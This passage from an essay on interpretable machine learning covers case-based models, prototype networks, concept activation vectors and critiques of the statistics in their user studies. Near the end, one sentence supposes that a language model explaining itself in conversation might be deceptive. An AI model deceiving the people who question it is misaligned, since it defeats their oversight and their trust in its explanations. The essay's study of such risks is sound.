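Those tests also contain an error. The researchers report using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes in rating by size and gives each rank, $r_i$, a plus or minus sign according to the direction of the change. The usual test statistic is

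$$z=\frac{\sum_i \pm r_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}}$$

The statistic is largest when everyone's rating moves in the same direction, and it cannot exceed the square root of the number of pairs. For 24 pairs the limit is about 4.9, but the eight reported values range from 6.08 to 6.13. The largest would require at least 38 pairs. A table caption in the same report instead describes four groups of four participants, which makes 16 people and a limit of 4.

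One possible explanation is that the researchers actually ran the unpaired version of the test, which treats the before and after ratings as two separate groups. With 24 ratings in each group, this version gives values between about 5.9 and 6.9 if every later rating is higher than every earlier one. The ratings are not public, so this is a guess.

The error casts doubt on the reported statistics and the number of observations behind them, but gives little reason to doubt that agreement rose. If all 24 participants had raised their rating, a correct signed-rank test would still give a p-value below 0.001. Without the ratings, however, readers can't tell how much agreement improved or whether it improved for every participant.

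### The teacher studies

Glassman had helped build OverCode, a system that groups Python solutions from large classes. It gives the same name to variables that behave the same way, so that superficially different programs look alike. For the teacher studies, iBCM used OverCode's output and represented each program by the variable names and Python keywords it contained. Each cluster's prototype was one student's program, with red boxes around the important words.

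Kim and colleagues first ran a pilot study in which three teachers wrote a grading rubric and comments for students. The teachers used three displays: the raw programs, OverCode's versions of them, and OverCode's versions grouped by iBCM. They reported that iBCM let them give feedback on a larger share of the submissions, and they liked starting from a few prototypes instead of a long list. These findings are the teachers' impressions, and the researchers present the study as a proof of concept.

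Even one program that didn't seem to belong in a cluster confused the teachers in the pilot, who, Glassman writes, did not fully understand that the clustering was probabilistic. She suggests letting them remove such a program and rerun the model. Kim and colleagues suggest introducing iBCM as a tool for discovery instead of organisation. The teachers also wanted to work with larger features than individual words, such as the structure of the code.

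Kim then ran a bigger study for her doctorate, with twelve people who had taught introductory Python. They explored 554 student solutions to prepare for homework review sessions, and had ten minutes per assignment to list all the different approaches students had taken. They used iBCM for some assignments. For others they used BCM with a button that brought up another ready-made grouping, which made the comparison stronger than in the laboratory study. Kim had prepared thirty of these groupings by restarting the sampler, and nobody clicked the button more than 12 times.

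Afterwards, the teachers answered 15 survey questions, and Kim found statistically significant results in favour of iBCM on 12 of them. She published the wording and p-values for 11 questions, nine of which compared the two tools:

| iBCM compared with BCM plus regrouping | p-value |
|---|---|
| Helped more to explore the full spectrum of submissions | < 0.001 |
| Helped more to discover different types of submission | < 0.004 |
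| Was more useful for identifying important features | < 0.008 |
| Was more likeable | < 0.01 |
| Left teachers more satisfied with their own performance | < 0.01 |
| Contributed more to completing the task | < 0.04 |
| Was the tool teachers relied on more | 0.085 |
| Increased productivity more | 0.09 |
| Showed teachers more different types of submission | 0.35 |

The teachers also agreed that it was helpful to be able to change the important features (p < 0.001) and the prototypes (p < 0.008).

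With 12 people, a two-sided signed-rank test can only give a p-value below 0.001 if at least 11 of them lean the same way, which would be strong agreement. But each teacher filled in the survey twice, and Kim doesn't say whether the test counted 12 people or 24 surveys. Counting the surveys separately would repeat the problem in the recipe experiment.

The last row of the table is the most important, because finding different approaches was the teachers' task. They felt that iBCM helped them do this, but they didn't report seeing significantly more types of submission with it. The lists they wrote could have provided an objective measure, but Kim doesn't report how many approaches they contained. The recipe experiment had already shown that people's preferences can differ from their performance.

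Some of the teachers' comments suggest that control had drawbacks. One wrote that with the ready-made groupings they had "fewer insights (but I was more sure of them)". Another felt that BCM had forced them to read the code properly instead of skimming it. Others valued being able to choose examples and keywords that interested them, and a few said iBCM was useful for collections too large to read in full. The study couldn't test its use on such collections well, since a teacher can look through a good part of a few hundred short programs in ten minutes.

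## How the idea continued in prototype networks and in Kim's work at Google

After BCM, Rudin and Kim both kept explaining models by example. Rudin's group built classifiers that predict by comparing new cases with prototypes, while Kim went to Google and worked mostly on explaining already trained neural networks.

### Prototypes inside a neural network

Bayesian Patchworks, by Moghaddass and Rudin, is closest to BCM. It keeps the extra weight on an example's feature values, but it uses labelled data, and several past patients vote on a new patient's features and diagnosis.

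*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) built the idea into a neural network and cited BCM as closely related work. For handwritten digits, the network compresses each 784-pixel image into a code of 40 numbers. It learns 15 prototypes, which are points in the same 40-dimensional space. To classify an image, it measures the squared distance from the image's code to each prototype and turns a weighted sum of the distances into a probability for each digit. A decoder converts the prototypes back into pictures that people can look at.

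These prototypes are not members of the data. Training only pulls them towards it, by penalising the average squared distance from each prototype $p_j$ to the nearest encoded training image $f(x_i)$:

$$R_1=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_i\lVert p_j-f(x_i)\rVert^2$$

A second penalty keeps a prototype near every training image. Without the first penalty, the decoded prototypes did not look like real images. Even with both, a prototype can be a composite. When the researchers trained the network to recognise the angle of a car, all the prototypes had the same "average" colour. That does no harm when colour is irrelevant, but it could not happen in BCM, where every prototype is a real example from the data. The network also has no equivalent of BCM's subspaces, because the 40 numbers have no names that a user could read.

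### How "this looks like that" works

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, brought back the real example. They write that their work relates "very closely" to BCM. Their prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, compares parts of images instead of whole ones. They tested it on photographs of 200 bird species, and it classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. A conventional image network converts the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid. Each cell contains a list of numbers, $z$, that describes one patch of the image.
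2. ProtoPNet compares every cell with every prototype $p$, which is a list of the same length. There are ten prototypes for each species. The similarity score is

$$s(z,p)=\log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest of the 49 scores.
4. It multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up to get a total for each species. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

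The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite. If $\epsilon$ were 0.0001, an exact match would score about 9.2 and a patch at a squared distance of 1 would score about 0.7. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 against a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 against a prototype of its wing. The network weighted these and the other scores and added them up to reach the right answer.

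During training, the prototypes first move freely, as in the earlier network, and then ProtoPNet replaces each one with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species. Chen and colleagues call this step projection and prove that it leaves confident, correct predictions unchanged if the prototypes move only a short distance. BCM doesn't need projection because its prototypes are real observations from the start. Unlike a BCM prototype, which is a whole observation such as a recipe, a ProtoPNet prototype is a piece of one photograph, so the explanation for one prediction can combine a head, a wing and a foot from different birds.

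The patch partly fills the role of the subspace by showing where to look, but it doesn't show whether the wing's colour, shape or texture matters. *OPAL* (2026), which presents a newer prototype network, describes LucidPPN, one attempt to separate colour from shape.

ProtoPNet's standard for prototypes is stricter than BCM's. BCM can mark a feature as important even if other clusters share it, whereas ProtoPNet's training penalizes patches from one species that lie close to another species' prototypes. Some prototypes still showed background, and Chen and colleagues offer a way to prune them.

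On cropped photographs, adding prototypes to image networks lowered their accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points. This mattered at the time because many people assumed that an interpretable image classifier would be much less accurate.

### Whether people see the same similarity

BCM's users can check a match themselves, for example by seeing whether a recipe contains beer. But ProtoPNet's users see two patches and a score, and have to guess what the patches have in common.

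Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that this guess can be wrong. In one experiment, they added noise too faint for people to notice, and ProtoPNet then matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach with a high score, though it still named the right species. Such noise has to be designed to fool the network, so the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary photographs.

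In their other, more worrying experiment, they compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEGs, as might happen when data come from several sources. The network learned to rely on traces of the compression. Similarity scores dropped sharply on uncompressed test photographs of those species, although the pictures looked almost the same to people. A user who saw a matching wing would have had no hint that compression affected the score. Training against such disturbances made ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate. Hoffmann and colleagues describe their paper as a call for caution and accept that prototypes are generally useful.

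In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether prototypes help people judge whether a prediction is correct. The first author is Sunnie Kim of Princeton, not Been Kim. Each of their studies had 50 online participants. Participants who saw one prediction at a time with ProtoPNet's explanation believed 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the incorrect ones, so they did no better than chance on the incorrect ones.

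In a harder task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the right one. They succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 71.2% with GradCAM, a post-hoc method that highlights the important regions of an image. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Both results are for photographs that the networks had classified correctly. When the network was wrong, the success rate with GradCAM fell to 26.4%, and the researchers didn't run that test for ProtoPNet. The two methods also used different interfaces, so the comparison is loose.

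Sunnie Kim and colleagues also report a gap between ProtoPNet's similarity scores and people's ratings, because they found no significant correlation between them. The two correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, and the paper's wording implies that negative values mean agreement. The lack of significance is weaker evidence of a gap than it sounds, because the p-values match a test on only ten data points, for which even −0.52 is too small to be significant.

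*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study asked for overly fine ratings and hid the network's activation values. This is a fair criticism of what the study measured, but the study's researchers had simplified the display after pilot studies. A full ProtoPNet explanation contains ten prototypes with their source images, heatmaps, scores and weights. If ordinary users can't cope with all of that, the simplified version may be closer to what they would use.

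### Repairing prototypes, and where the networks stand now

Other researchers responded by improving the networks. Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024), in *This Looks Better than That*, tuned ProtoPNets for accuracy and three measures of prototype quality, such as whether a prototype keeps matching the same part of the bird. They also describe a variant that shows many patches for each prototype, making it easier to see what the patches share. One of their models reached 86.2% accuracy on uncropped bird photographs, compared with 80.8% for three combined networks in the original ProtoPNet paper.

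Rudin's group also let users correct the model, as iBCM had. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) keep the prototypes fixed and compute a set of weightings that classify almost equally well. When a user rejects a prototype, the program searches the set for a weighting that gives it no weight. If there is none, the program warns the user that accuracy would fall.

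To test this, they planted coloured squares in the training photographs of 100 species and asked 31 lay people to remove the prototypes that focused on them. Participants removed about 81 prototypes each. Computation took 2.1 minutes on average, compared with 93.7 for an earlier method, and accuracy fell by only 0.5 percentage points. This shows that people can quickly remove a flaw they can see, but compression traces, unlike coloured squares, are not easy to spot.

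The warnings resemble iBCM's messages about conflicts between the user and the data. When the researchers ignored one warning and removed the prototype from a skin cancer model, accuracy fell from 70.4% to 57.9%. They cite neither BCM nor iBCM, so they seem to have reached the same idea independently. *OPAL* credits ProtoPNet with introducing the "case-based reasoning paradigm", although Li and colleagues had already applied case-based reasoning to images, and the term is decades older.

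Donnelly and colleagues call ProtoPNets the dominant type of interpretable model in computer vision, though interpretable models are a small part of that field. Willard and colleagues note that practitioners still tend to choose ordinary networks, partly because prototype networks are hard to train. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, conclude from earlier user studies that prototype networks are not yet reliable enough for AI-assisted decisions. Researchers are also still trying to fix prototypes that mix several features. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a system in which users help split such prototypes, such as one that responded to both a red wing and a leg.

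### Kim adds the cases that do not fit

Kim next addressed a weakness of BCM, which is that users learn little about unusual cases from one typical case. In "Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!" (2016), she and two co-authors added "criticisms", real cases that the prototypes represent badly.

*Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains that the method, called MMD-critic, chooses prototypes whose distribution matches the whole data set as closely as possible. It then chooses criticisms where the two differ most. The difference at a point $x$ is given by a witness function:

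$$w(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}k(x,x_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}k(x,p_j)$$

The function $k$ measures how similar two cases are. The first term is the average similarity of $x$ to all $n$ cases in the data, and the second is its average similarity to the $m$ prototypes. If all the prototypes were beef chilis, a vegetarian chili would get a high value, because it would resemble some of the data but none of the prototypes.

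This method keeps BCM's rule that examples must be real, but drops the subspace of important features. According to *SAMOSA* (2025), people in a pilot study classified items most accurately when they saw both prototypes and criticisms. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) reports better results with a different method. It chooses as prototypes the images that a network still classifies correctly after ten small adversarial changes, and as criticisms those that the network misclassifies after one.

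Kim also wanted the field to test its claims more carefully. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), a lack of agreement about the definition, aims and practices of interpretability research motivated Doshi-Velez and Kim to write *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They distinguish between tests with real users doing real tasks, tests with people doing simplified tasks, and tests without people. BCM's recipe experiment is the second kind of test, and the iBCM teacher study is close to the first.

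### Testing a trained network for a concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Kim's best-known later method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). TCAV measures how much a concept such as "striped" affects a trained network's predictions. A person chooses the examples used to test the network, whereas BCM itself chooses examples to show to a person.

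The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then feeds both through the network and records the activity of the neurons in one layer. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two sets. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept activation vector, $v$. For each photograph $x$ of a zebra, TCAV then calculates

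$$S(x)=\nabla h\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v$$

where $f(x)$ is the layer's activity and $h$ is the network's score for "zebra". The gradient $\nabla h$ shows how the score would respond to a small change in each neuron, so $S(x)$ is positive if a small step towards "striped" would raise the score.

Suppose the layer had only two neurons, with $v=(0.8,\,0.6)$ and a gradient of $(2,\,-1)$ for one photograph. Then $S(x)=1.6-0.6=1.0$, so stripes raise the network's "zebra" output for this photograph. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive. If it were positive for 80 out of 100, the score would be 0.8. Because only the sign of $S(x)$ counts, a tiny positive effect in every photograph would give a score of 1.

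Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces some vector. The researchers therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard the concept unless its average score differs significantly from 0.5. This removes many meaningless results, but it doesn't show that a concept matters much. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.1 between them, an average score of 0.52 would easily pass.

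In two widely used image networks, TCAV showed that "red" mattered for identifying fire engines and that "female" was highly relevant to identifying aprons. These concepts were not among the networks' training labels, which makes the method useful for finding biases that the developers did not anticipate.

The paper cites BCM twice, once to support the claim that examples are a good way for people to interact with models, and once in a list of models that are interpretable by design. The second citation helps explain Kim's change of direction, because the paper says that such models may be "costly for users who already have a working high performance model" and that there is a growing need for methods that require no retraining.

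Later work has focused more on what people can learn from a trained model. Kim co-wrote a study, published in 2025, in which four chess grandmasters learned concepts extracted from the chess program AlphaZero. They studied example positions, so the explanations again relied on real cases. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model should explain itself in conversation, keeping track of what the user understands and adapting to it. iBCM was also interactive, but its users' feedback changed the clusters, whereas the main aim of this proposal is to change the user's understanding. Kim and her colleagues acknowledge that the approach is hard to evaluate, because the user's replies are part of the method, and that it is less suitable for high-stakes safety work, where the model might be deceptive.

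### The dispute over post-hoc explanation

Rudin's group rejects explanations produced after training, especially for high-stakes decisions. Li and colleagues argue that it is easy to produce several convincing but contradictory explanations of the same prediction, none of them correct. Chen and colleagues add that the image patches that most strongly activate an ordinary network aren't prototypes, because the network doesn't use them in its calculations. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, criticizes review papers for failing to distinguish explaining a black box from designing an interpretable model.

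Kim's own results support part of this. In the TCAV work, she and her colleagues put captions on training images and worked out whether each network relied on the caption or the picture. They then showed 50 people saliency maps, a common post-hoc method that marks important pixels. People identified the right answer from the maps only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. TCAV's scores closely matched the known answer, but the researchers did not test whether people understood those scores better.

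The two sides differ most clearly over a model that already works. The TCAV paper examines a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. TCAV indicated that, for grade 1, the network gave weight to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2. This fitted a known error, since the network often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor who advised the researchers said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight. TCAV offers no way to do this, whereas iBCM or Rudin's editable networks would at least let a user try.

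Rudin's position is strongest where an interpretable model is about as accurate as the one it would replace, as ProtoPNet nearly was at classifying birds, because there is then little reason to accept an explanation that might be wrong. Her position is weaker where no such replacement exists, or where an organisation will keep using its current model whatever researchers recommend, because refusing to use post-hoc methods would then leave people with no explanation.

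A built-in explanation also explains less of the model than it may seem to. ProtoPNet's scores determine its prediction, but a conventional image network produces them, and that network remains unexplained. In the JPEG experiment, the explanation accurately reflected the calculation but still misled users.

Some recent methods fall between the two positions. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) and *OPAL* both describe splitting the final classification stage of a trained network into prototypes for parts of objects. This preserves the original accuracy and doesn't require retraining the underlying image network. It partly answers the objection that post-hoc prototypes play no role in the prediction, and it removes much of the burden that led Kim away from models like BCM. But the prototypes still depend on the network's own measure of similarity, so they don't solve the problem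 that Hoffmann and colleagues found.
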